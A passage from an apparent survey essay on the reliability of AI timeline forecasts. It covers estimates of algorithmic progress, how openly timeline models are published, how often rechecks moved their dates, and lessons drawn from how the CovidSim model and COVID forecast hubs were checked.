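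The 3,360x is a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ operations to 2023 models that used about 10²². Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives a range from 485x to almost 36,000x. The comparison with earlier work also uses two different periods. Gundlach and colleagues report that their total falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, but their total covers 2012 to 2023 and the 22,000x starts in 2014. At the 2.83x a year they quote for the earlier study, eleven years would give about 93,000x, and the shortfall would be a factor of 28.

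Forethought and Epoch AI have converted the same result into different rates. An earlier version of the paper reported a total gain of about 21,000x at a larger scale. Forethought spreads that gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling every seven months, or every thirteen months if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 2.23x a year for essentially the same total, or a doubling every ten months, which implies a period of about twelve years.

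Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a newer experiment. They trained models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data improved efficiency by 12.0x over the period, and better recipes by 3.7x. Together they improved it by 1.57x a year, about half the usual estimate of 3x. That compounds to roughly 15x over six years, less than the 44x you'd get by multiplying the two gains.

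Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models was unimportant, since much of it made larger training runs possible. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. Their result supports the blogger Beren Millidge's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress computation doesn't explain. It is good evidence about small models, but it can't establish the rate of algorithmic progress at the scale of the leading companies.

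### The range of estimates

In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 study, collected the published estimates and found that their uncertainty ranges together spanned about 1.1x to 300x a year. One of the higher estimates comes from Aaron Scher, who chose capability levels and tracked how quickly the computation needed to reach them fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to combine many tests into one capability score. It had too few suitable AI models to test whether progress depends on scale.

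| Source | Gain per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Retrained image classifiers |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | Published models, scored on text prediction |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | Published models, combined benchmark scores |
| Scher | 16x | Published models at fixed capability levels |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 |
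| Patel and Han | 1.6x | Small experiments on recipes and data |
| Epoch AI | 10x | Ho's best guess, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x |

The lowest language model figures come from small experiments with known training methods, and the highest come from comparing finished products. Gains that grow with scale would produce this pattern, but products also include things the experiments leave out, such as unpublished data and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant). Companies may also tune products to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the rate of progress. Ho's 10x and the 2024 study's 3x aren't directly comparable, because only Ho's figure is meant to include post-training.

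Updated data has widened the 95% interval around 3x to between 1.5x and 64x. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a reference for governments, cites a 2024 study for a range of 2x to 6x, which matches the original interval.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

Davidson reused Cotra's rate, and more recent work also draws on a small group of published estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies published rates for hardware, investment and algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for algorithms and cites three sources, two of them by Ho. According to Forethought, a proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence also uses 3x a year, partly to justify restricting research on algorithms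 as well as the size of training runs.

Suppose three teams build separate models, which place the milestone 11, 12 and 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. All three assume that computation grows 3.6x a year and take their estimate of algorithmic progress from the same paper.

| Shared rate of algorithmic progress | 11 orders | 12 orders | 13 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57x a year | 14.6 years | 16.0 years | 17.3 years |
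| 3x a year | 10.6 years | 11.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 10x a year | 7.1 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years |

For any given rate, the three models' dates fall within three years of each other. This agreement doesn't confirm the dates, because the models share the rate, and an error in it moves all three dates by about four years or more. Adding a fourth model with the same input would make the agreement look stronger without making the date more reliable.

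The shared rate has a second effect in models where AI speeds up research. Modellers, like Davidson, estimate the returns to research from past growth in efficiency. If returns are above one, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power, and if they are below one, it fades. Raising the rate from 3x to 10x roughly doubles the estimated returns (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1), which could move them from below one to above one. If much of the past efficiency gain came from larger training runs, the returns to research are lower than this calculation implies.

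*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how much can depend on the rate of efficiency progress. Its model draws each parameter from a range, and self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the runs. It occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli takes the rate from the same literature as the other models, so this model is no more independent than they are, but its results do reflect the disagreement between sources.

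### What only the companies can check

Besiroglu and colleagues could test the Chinchilla formula because DeepMind had published a figure with a point for each run, and because one of the Chinchilla authors answered questions. Outsiders have nothing comparable for most leading models. An estimate of algorithmic progress needs each model's capability, release date and training computation, and companies often don't disclose the training computation.

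With so few data points, a single pair of models can produce absurd estimates. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that trend continued for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Undisclosed training methods can distort the comparison too. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Researchers usually count only the small model's training computation, so the reduction looks like algorithmic progress even though someone had to train the large model first. Outsiders can exclude known cases, but they may not know which recent models used distillation or synthetic data.

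Progress in post-training is even harder to estimate, because companies publish too little about the computation it uses for anyone to fit a trend. Anthropic's safety policy includes an informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training, but Epoch AI points out that it comes with no reasoning. A leading company could learn a great deal by training models with an old recipe on current data, and with a current recipe on old data, at close to full scale. Outside researchers lack the computing power and private datasets to run that experiment. If a company has already run it, they would need the results and training records to check the rate the company calculated.

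## How open the models are and how often rechecks changed their answers

Outsiders who re-ran or rebuilt a timeline model usually got a different date. The original authors rarely changed their date in response, although some later revised their models substantially. The comparison below also includes two smaller models that work differently from the rest.

### Two smaller models

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors, written for Open Philanthropy, deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. In its simplest version, every year since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence:

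chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of failed years, and *p* is the chance of success you would have given the first year. After 64 failed years, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is 4% if *p* is 1/300, 9% if *p* is 1/100 and 1.5% if *p* is 1/1,000. Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, because he also tried counting research effort and computing power as attempts. Anyone can redo this calculation, but the answer depends mostly on *p*, which is a judgement.

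Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) starts from the scaling law for language models. The loss that remains with unlimited computation reflects how unpredictable human writing is. The gap between an AI's loss and this minimum measures how much evidence each token gives a judge trying to tell the AI's text from a person's. If the gap is so small that the judge could read a whole scientific paper and still not know which wrote it, the AI can in effect write such papers. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to train such an AI. Epoch treats this as an upper bound because another method may need less.

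The mistake in the Chinchilla formula's constants hardly matters for most timeline models, which don't use them, but this model relies on the formula directly. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 3 × 10³² operations with the original unrounded constants and about 3 × 10³⁰ with the refitted ones. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the difference is about two years. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any training run in the data.

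### Scores on the checklist

In the table, "part" means that an outsider can get some of what the item requires, but something important is missing. A dash means no score.

| Model | Code | Parameter sources | Data | Version history | Uncertainty range | Outside reviews | Adjustments explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors (2020) | yes | yes | yes | no | part | yes | yes |
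| Roodman (2020) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | none made |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | by hand | part | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | yes | part | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct Approach (2023) | part | part | part | – | yes | – | – |
| GATE (2025) | part | part | yes | part | part | yes | none made |
| *AI 2027* model (2025) | yes | part | yes | part | part | yes | part |
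| AI Futures Model (2025) | part | part | part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uplift model (2026) | yes | part | part | yes | part | part | yes |

Only the uplift model, which is one line long, gets a "yes" for both code and version history. You can read the older models' code, but it is hard to tell which version produced the published number. The AI Futures Model has a dated post explaining each revision, but the model itself is available as a website rather than as readable code.

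A high score doesn't mean a model is good. Roodman's model scores about as high as any, but its oldest data points are little better than guesses.

### What the repositories contain

The public code for Davidson's takeoff model has a licence but no numbered release, and Epoch AI still labelled it "Work in progress" in April 2026. The inputs are in a separate online spreadsheet, so the code's change history may not show when somebody changed a parameter.

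Jurkovic and Lifland invite other people to run the code for *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* with new parameters or extend it. As of March 2026, the project's page listed no releases and no licence, so the terms for reuse are unclear. It keeps the original model and the May 2025 version in separate folders, which serves much of the same purpose as tagging a version.

Neither project's front page mentions a permanent archive. Both use Poetry, a tool that installs the software libraries a program needs, which should make them easier to run later. It is unclear whether they still run on current software.

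A search found no public repository for GATE or the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI publishes GATE's equations, so someone could rebuild the model with enough work. The AI Futures Project recommends its website as the best way to try its model. The website makes it easy to change parameters, but if the developers update it, readers can't run an earlier version.

METR measures an input to timeline forecasts and doesn't forecast a date itself, but its records are the easiest to follow. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), links to code for reproducing the figures, and METR has kept its data and update log public.

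### How machine learning papers compare

Missing version numbers may matter less than you'd expect. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to replicate 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest.

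| What the original authors shared | Attempted | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers whose authors shared code and data, 33% of those whose authors shared only data, and 50% overall. Poor code documentation and uncertainty about which version the authors had used did not prevent success. Neither of the two papers whose authors shared code only in a form that nobody could inspect could be reproduced, and Gundersen and colleagues conclude that this is like sharing no code at all. That is a bad sign for models available only as websites, although people can at least test different inputs on a website.

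The sample is very small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The definition of success is also generous. One paper counted as fully reproduced after the team completed one of its ten experiments. Another counted as partly reproduced after the team completed eight of its 68 experiments and only one of the eight agreed with the original.

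The timeline models mostly resemble the favourable group, since outsiders can read the code or formula for six of the nine. But a similar success rate would be little evidence that their dates are right, because outsiders can perfectly reproduce the results of a model whose growth rate is badly wrong.

Shared code doesn't always run. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers ran other people's published code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the results. Asking the original researchers for help seems to make a large difference. In another study Gundersen and colleagues cite, the success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after the replicator contacted the original researchers.

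### Thirteen rechecks

The table below includes published work that re-ran, rebuilt or closely examined the code of a timeline model. Each publication counts once. A date counts as moved if it shifted by at least a year in the checker's main result. The table excludes checks of shared inputs, such as METR's time horizons, and reviews without a new calculation, such as Greenblatt's *GATE review*. It also excludes Cotra's 2022 move to 2040, because that was a personal median rather than a new model result.

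Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reworks Cotra's notebook. Hobbhahn assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of Cotra's 2 to 3.5, and that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's operations per second, instead of ten times the brain's rate. Hobbhahn also changed the weights on the anchors. The best-guess median was 2036, the aggressive median was 2032, and Hobbhahn's "independent impression" was 2041.

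| Who | Model | Kind of check | Before | After | Original authors' response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbhahn | Biological anchors | New inputs and changed assumptions | 2052 | 2036 | None found |
| Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar | Biological anchors | New inputs | 46% by 2050 | 20% by 2050 | None found |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Biological anchors | Changed assumptions | 2052 | Hardly changed | None found |
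| EA Forum critic | Full Takeoff Model | Code reading | 2040 | About two years earlier | Davidson commented on a draft and defended his approach |
| Kannegieter | Full Takeoff Model | Parameter tracing | 2040 | 2045 | Davidson encouraged publication |
| Crox, *Takeoff speeds update* | Full Takeoff Model | New inputs | 2040 | Late 2028 | Davidson discussed it and made suggestions |
| Titotal | *AI 2027* model | Code reading | 2027–28 | No new date | Accepted several points and paid a bounty |
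| Kwa, *A simpler AI timelines model* | AI Futures Model | Changed assumptions | Late 2030 | 2032, for a different milestone | None found |
| AI Futures Project, June 2025 | *AI 2027* model | Changed assumptions | 2027–28 | 2029–30 | Own work |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | *AI 2027* model | Changed assumptions | January 2027 | December 2031 | Own work |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI Futures Model | New inputs | Late 2029 and early 2032 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Own work |
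| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AI Futures Model | Changed assumptions | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Little change | Own work |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI Futures Model | New inputs | About the end of 2028 | February 2027 | Own work |

Five of the eight outside rechecks moved the date, three of them earlier and two later, but none of the original authors published a new headline date and credited a recheck for it. Titotal's critique came closest, since Lifland said changes resulting from it might plausibly move his median.

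When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its own model, the date moved later in two of three cases. New inputs moved the date in all four cases, two by outsiders (already counted among the five) and two by the models' own authors. Hobbhahn's rework also used new inputs, but it is not counted here because it changed assumptions at the same time. People tend to re-run a model when they have noticed that it no longer matches the world, which makes it less impressive that new inputs moved the date every time.

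None of the thirteen rechecks set out only to reproduce the published number. The closest is Davidson's Python version of Roodman's fitting, and Davidson was Roodman's colleague. Several checkers presumably ran the original settings before changing them, but nobody seems to have thought a matching result worth a separate post.

The size of a change also depends on which starting date is used. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 for Davidson's model and 2030 for Crox's update, a change of 13 years. The change in the table is between 11 and 12 years.

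### Whether coding errors matter less

So far, the coding errors with a known effect on a forecast have changed it less than inputs and model structure have. The interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* model accounted for less than a year, and METR's misplaced penalty accounted for about six weeks of progress. Epoch's growth rates alone moved Davidson's date by more than five years, and Kannegieter's single parameter moved it by five. Most of the five-year delay in December 2025 came from the authors rethinking how AI research works.

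Even a small error can be awkward to correct for when it affects forecasts in different directions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the penalty lengthened strong models' 50% horizons but generally shortened 80% horizons for every model. Fixing it therefore makes forecasts based on recent 50% horizons slightly later and those based on 80% horizons slightly earlier.

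Coding errors may not usually be minor. The Chinchilla mistake, a fault in a fitting program, shifts the Direct Approach's result by about two years. GATE's apparent mismatch of base years equals more than two years of growth at the measured rate, though it isn't clear whether this is a coding error or a bad input. Only two of the eight outside rechecks examined the code closely. Authors are also more likely to notice a bug that produces a ridiculous date than one that produces the date they expected.

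The evidence on model structure is also mixed. After simplifying the AI Futures Model, Kwa concluded that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because changing one parameter in the original model could move Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, to 2049. Kwa would answer that time horizons are too poorly defined to support such a parameter. That is a reason to prefer the simpler model, although its parameters are also educated guesses.

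### What the tally misses

Seven of the thirteen rechecks concern the *AI 2027* model or its successor, three concern Cotra's model, and three concern Davidson's. The remaining models have none. The number of rechecks probably reflects a model's fame more than its quality, so these counts can't show which models would best withstand rechecking.

The published record almost certainly exaggerates how often a recheck changes the answer, because someone who reruns Cotra's spreadsheet and gets the original 2052 has little to write about. Checkers may also look for faults whose correction would move the answer in the direction they already favour. Hobbhahn anticipated this suspicion and wrote that the disagreements came first and led to the shorter timeline. Hobbhahn also warned that the changes made to Cotra's code might be incorrect, and hardly anyone checks rechecks for such errors.

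Davidson was in contact with all three outside checkers of his model. This probably made their checks more accurate, and it is much better than ignoring them. But he may also have talked the checkers out of some objections that readers would have wanted to see.

Credit is especially hard to assign when a rebuild follows a critique. Titotal's critique and the *AI 2027* model's new dates both appeared in June 2025, though the name of the folder in the code repository suggests that the update was made in May, so the critique may not have prompted it. But titotal had questioned the speed-up formula well before the December rebuild, and may therefore deserve some credit for that rebuild, although not enough to count it as an outside correction.

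An audit that chose its models in advance and published every result would avoid most of these problems. A search found no such audit. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), a survey from Epoch, was the closest match. It summarises and compares several models and forecasts. Gundersen and colleagues allowed 40 hours per study, and at that rate one person could attempt all nine models in about nine weeks.

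## How epidemic models are checked

Nobody seems to have checked an AI timeline model solely to see whether its published number could be reproduced. An epidemic model with far more influence over policy was checked this way within eleven weeks of publication.

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London used the CovidSim model for Report 9, a paper it published on 16 March 2020. Report 9 estimated that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government took no measures against COVID-19. The country locked down soon afterwards, and many people cite the report as one of the main reasons.

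CovidSim simulates individual people, who are placed on a map according to population density and can infect each other in households, schools, universities and workplaces. The user chooses a set of policies, such as closing schools or quarantining households, and the program counts the deaths. Infections are random, so runs with different random numbers give different epidemics.

### Code that arrived six weeks late

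The Imperial group published Report 9 without its code, about 15,000 lines that the lab had adapted from earlier models. *Accuracy of COVID modeling code* (Alexander, 2020) dates the public release to 27 April, six weeks later. By then programmers had rewritten the code to clean it up, so outsiders did not receive the version that had produced the report.

Critics attacked it at once. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, listed their complaints in Communications of the ACM. The code had few comments, the original was reportedly a single enormous file, and readers had to infer some assumptions from the code. The report had apparently not been peer reviewed. David Davis, a member of parliament, objected to "secret and potentially flawed calculations", and opponents of the lockdown made the same argument.

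Most of these complaints are that the code was hard to check. They don't show that its results were wrong, and Wooldridge thought later analysis had found no fundamental flaw. Ferguson defended the code by saying there had been no time for better software engineering. He later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives, so a delay to tidy the code could have led to more deaths. The lack of time is a good reason for publishing messy code, but a weaker reason for not publishing the code at all.

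The complaint about runs that differed was more serious. A simulation takes its random numbers from a sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed, so two runs with the same seed and inputs should match exactly. If they don't, a checker can't easily tell an error from chance. According to a Telegraph article reposted in the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020), researchers in Edinburgh ran CovidSim twice with identical settings, except that the second run reused a network file from the first, and got quite different results. The developers supplied a fix, but also replied that the model is random and that users should average many runs. Averaging is a good way to handle the randomness that the modellers intended, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a fault in creating or loading a file, which could push every run in the same direction.

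### What CODECHECK certified

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded CODECHECK in 2019 to run the code behind scientific papers and certify whether it reproduces their results. His certificate for Report 9 came out on 29 May 2020 (CODECHECK, 2020).

Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* describes two comparisons. Eglen ran the new public code, and the output was identical to values that Ferguson had generated. Eglen's results differed from the figures printed in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%, for three reasons. The new code always gives the same answer for the same seed and number of processor threads, it uses slightly different population data, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one.

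The certificate therefore applies to the rewritten program. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues also tested the original program, which Imperial had kept closed, in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021). They reproduced Report 9 exactly on the Azure cloud service but not on a Linux machine, and stopped trying because Imperial no longer supported that version of the program.

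John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who had helped to clean up the code, said it did better in automated analysis than a lot of more modern code. The bugs that people fixed were mostly in unused parts of the program. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reported the successful reproduction, but also that software engineers had called the code "horrible". Both judgements can be right, because badly written code can still do the intended calculation.

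The University of Cambridge noted when it announced the result that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. Someone still had to check whether the model's inputs were sound and how much errors in them would change its output.

### Three parameters out of 940

Edeling and colleagues left the model unchanged and treated its inputs as uncertain. CovidSim has 940 inputs, though many, such as those for vaccines, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling's team tried 60 and kept the 19 that proved influential in early tests. They gave each a range and treated every value in it as equally likely.

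Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 19 parameters would take more than 500,000 runs. Edeling and colleagues used 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios, with a method that concentrates runs on the parameters that turn out to matter. In both scenarios, the government isolates people with suspected infections and quarantines their households. It also closes schools and universities and imposes social distancing whenever weekly intensive care cases pass an upper limit, then lifts these two measures when cases fall below a lower one.

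| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People each case infects at the start (R0) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start and end measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.1x | 2.0x |
| Variation due to the top three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

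Spread here means the standard deviation divided by the mean. The stricter scenario has fewer deaths but a larger spread, because a few runs produce far more deaths than the rest.

The three most influential parameters are the assumed effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before case isolation starts, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The first two describe how people would respond to policies that Britain had barely tried, so nobody had reliable values for them in March 2020.

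An amplification of two or three doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad, since just multiplying three such inputs together would amplify their average spread about 1.8 times. But it does mean that a single predicted figure leaves out a lot. For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, and the public code gives 9,500. When the inputs vary, the mean is almost twice that, and some unlikely outcomes are five or six times as high as the published figure. In the looser scenario, the model reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days with the standard inputs, but can reach that number in under 200 days with other reasonable inputs.

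The published figures were correct outputs of the model but were close to the bottom of the 68% interval. An independent expert had reproduced them to within about 5%, and anyone who knew only that might have thought they could be off by only about 5%.

Even the wider ranges mostly missed the deaths that occurred. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic takes off too slowly, and Edeling and colleagues think the real one must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, which also recovered the original predictions, found that a higher initial R0 would have given a good forecast. R0 was one of the settings that Edeling and colleagues held fixed within each scenario. Comparing the results with recorded deaths revealed this error, which a code check could not have found and varying the 19 parameters alone did not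 reveal.

Ferguson's group had not claimed that their settings would match the number of deaths in the following months. Their main conclusions were that the government would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Neither conclusion depends on whether the stricter scenario leads to 8,700 deaths or 20,000.

### Forecasts with a deadline and a score

Comparing predictions with outcomes is more informative when modellers commit to their predictions in advance. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect such predictions. Teams predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They had to submit their forecasts in a common format, in time for the combined forecast that the Hub published each week. The Hub kept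 every submission, so a team couldn't improve an old forecast without being noticed.

Most teams gave their forecasts as a set of ranges, such as a 50% interval and a 95% interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that some established scores don't work with this format because they need the full probability distribution. The Hub's evaluators therefore used the weighted interval score, which is lower for better forecasts. The score adds up the width of each interval and, if the outcome falls outside an interval, a penalty proportional to the size of the miss.

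The penalty for an 80% interval is a tenth of its width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose a team's 80% interval is 100 to 200 deaths. If 150 people die, the penalty is 10 points. If 230 die, it is 40, because the outcome was 30 above the interval. A team that predicted 0 to 400 would get a 40-point penalty in either case. The full score averages these penalties over all the intervals and includes the error in the median.

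Scores also tend to be lower in weeks with fewer deaths, because the errors are usually smaller. A team that skipped the winter surge would therefore look better than one that forecast through it. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a recent study of combined forecasts, corrects for this by comparing each pair of forecasts only on the dates that both cover.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on 556,050 predictions of deaths over 79 weeks in 55 places, mostly US states. Accuracy varied widely between models and over time. The combined forecast, or ensemble, was more consistent and beat every model that contributed to it.

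For much of this period, the ensemble took the median of the submitted values at each probability level, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. If three models had 90th percentiles of 1,000, 1,200 and 5,000 deaths, the ensemble would use 1,200, so one extreme forecast had little effect.

Twenty-four of the 28 models used reported case numbers as an input, so the ensemble was open to shared errors, just as timeline models that rely on one growth rate are. But the scores would have revealed such an error in the ensemble within weeks.

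### Separating a wrong assumption from a wrong model

Predictions for several months ahead depend on events that an epidemic model isn't built to predict, such as a new variant or a change of policy. If such a forecast fails, the model may be bad, or it may be good but the conditions it assumed didn't occur. The CovidSim results had the same ambiguity, because British policy did not follow the intensive care limits in either scenario.

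The Scenario Modeling Hub, which opened in December 2020, tried to separate the two by giving every team the same assumptions. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant, and set a high and a low value for each, which made four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four, usually without knowing which scenario would turn out closest to what happened.

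Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first checked the scenario assumptions against data. The real value fell between the high and low assumptions in 14 of the 19 pairs they could check, at least for most of the period. But unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 public rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. The teams took about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, so part of the 22 weeks had passed before anyone could use them, and Omicron made one round obsolete before it was released.

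Howerton and colleagues then scored the models only on the weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality, about 31% of the total. In these, the ensemble was among the best three performers for 39 of 42 targets. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome about 79% of the time. Howerton and colleagues call this near the target, which seems generous, since the intervals missed about one time in five instead of one in 20. The typical individual model did much worse. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome only about 40% of the time, so even experienced teams working from assumptions close to reality were far too confident.

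The ensemble did better partly because it preserved the disagreement between models. If one model predicts about 100 deaths and another predicts about 1,000, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast centred on 550, which neither model predicts. The Scenario Modeling Hub instead averaged probabilities, so the combined forecast gave weight to outcomes near both 100 and 1,000 and had a wide interval. From the fourth round, the Hub also dropped the highest and lowest values.

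Running a hub takes a lot of coordination but has become easier. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for collecting, combining and scoring submissions. This software could have let the Forecast Hub start even earlier in the pandemic.

### What a paper must report

Most epidemic models never go through a hub. They appear in ordinary papers, where the field has tried to improve practice with reporting checklists.

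GATHER, which a working group convened by the World Health Organization published in 2016, applies to estimates of health across countries or over time, such as the number of deaths from malaria in each country. Its 18 items include listing the data sources and explaining how readers can get the code. EPIFORGE, published in October 2021, applies to epidemic forecasts. According to *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, an international panel of modellers and users of models agreed on the list through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and revise their views between rounds. The list includes items on a study's goals, data, assumptions and evaluation.

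EPIFORGE is explicitly a standard for reporting, not for building models. A forecast with a badly chosen R0 could satisfy every item as long as the paper disclosed the value. Disclosure would still help, because readers could find the value and change it.

Several groups have measured how much modellers share. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022) used software to search 1,338 papers from 2019 and 2021 for statements about code and data, then corrected the results after checking a sample by hand. *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models* (Henderson, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) looked for working links in 100 randomly chosen papers and the 100 most cited. *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* (October 2025) surveyed European modelling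 teams about what they share.

| Source | Papers or studies | Shared code | Shared data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zavalis and Ioannidis | 1,338 from 2019 and 2021 | 26% | 41% |
| Henderson and colleagues, random | 100 from 2020 to 2022 | 19% | 67% |
| Henderson and colleagues, most cited | 100 from 2020 to 2022 | 48% | 80% |
| *Modelling practices* survey | 66 from 2020 to 2022 | 47% | – |

The figures in the data column vary partly because the researchers counted in different ways. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* found data with over 70% of the COVID-19 papers it sampled, and suggests that text-searching software missed some of the sharing in the larger study. The code figures are lower in every comparison. The European survey's 47% comes from only 11 institutions, so it may not be typical.

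Shared code was often not enough to reproduce the results. Henderson and colleagues ran all the code they could find on fresh virtual machines, with no time limit, and fixed small problems such as wrong file paths.

| | Random papers | Most cited papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a link to code | 19 | 48 |
| Fully reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| Partly reproduced | 8 | 22 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

Henderson and colleagues fully reproduced 4% of the papers in one group and 11% in the other. Among papers that came with code, they fully reproduced less than a quarter in each group. They usually failed because the code was incomplete, for example because it lacked a script or anything to draw the figures. It was very rare for the code to run properly and give different answers. They admit that probably very few of their own earlier papers would have passed.

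Only 18 of the 34 papers in journals that "mandate" code availability had a working link. Henderson and colleagues counted a journal as having a mandate if it required a statement about availability, and authors can meet that requirement by writing that the code is available on request. Papers in journals with such rules for data were more likely to share code, but this doesn't show that the rules caused the sharing. Zavalis and Ioannidis found shared data with 55% of papers in PLoS One, which has a strict data policy, and with about 22% of papers outside the three largest journals in their sample.

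There is little evidence on whether the checklists changed any of this. In Zavalis and Ioannidis's original figures, which they later corrected, code sharing rose from 17.6% in 2019 to 22.3% in 2021, a difference that could easily be chance, and data sharing fell slightly. EPIFORGE appeared too late in 2021 to have affected many of that year's papers. In 2021, 25% of COVID-19 papers shared code, compared with 14% of papers on other diseases, so public attention may have mattered more than any guideline.

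A search found no study that compared sharing before and after EPIFORGE, and none of the measured sharing rates goes beyond 2022. Reviewers do use the EPIFORGE checklist to grade papers. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease risk, turned it into nine criteria and marked each paper out of 18. But *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases*, a review from December 2025, four years after EPIFORGE, still describes a lack of suitable reporting guidelines and quality assessment tools for infectious disease models.

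## How climate projections and climate economics are checked

Climate modellers may have to wait thirty years to learn how good a projection was, while epidemic forecasters find out within weeks. People forecasting transformative AI are closer to the climate modellers' position. Climate scientists have dealt with the wait mainly by running many models under identical conditions and by scoring old projections against what happened. Physical climate models have done well in these tests. Climate economics relies more on judgement, and one of its most widely used recent results turned out to depend heavily on faulty data for a single country.

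### The same experiments for every model

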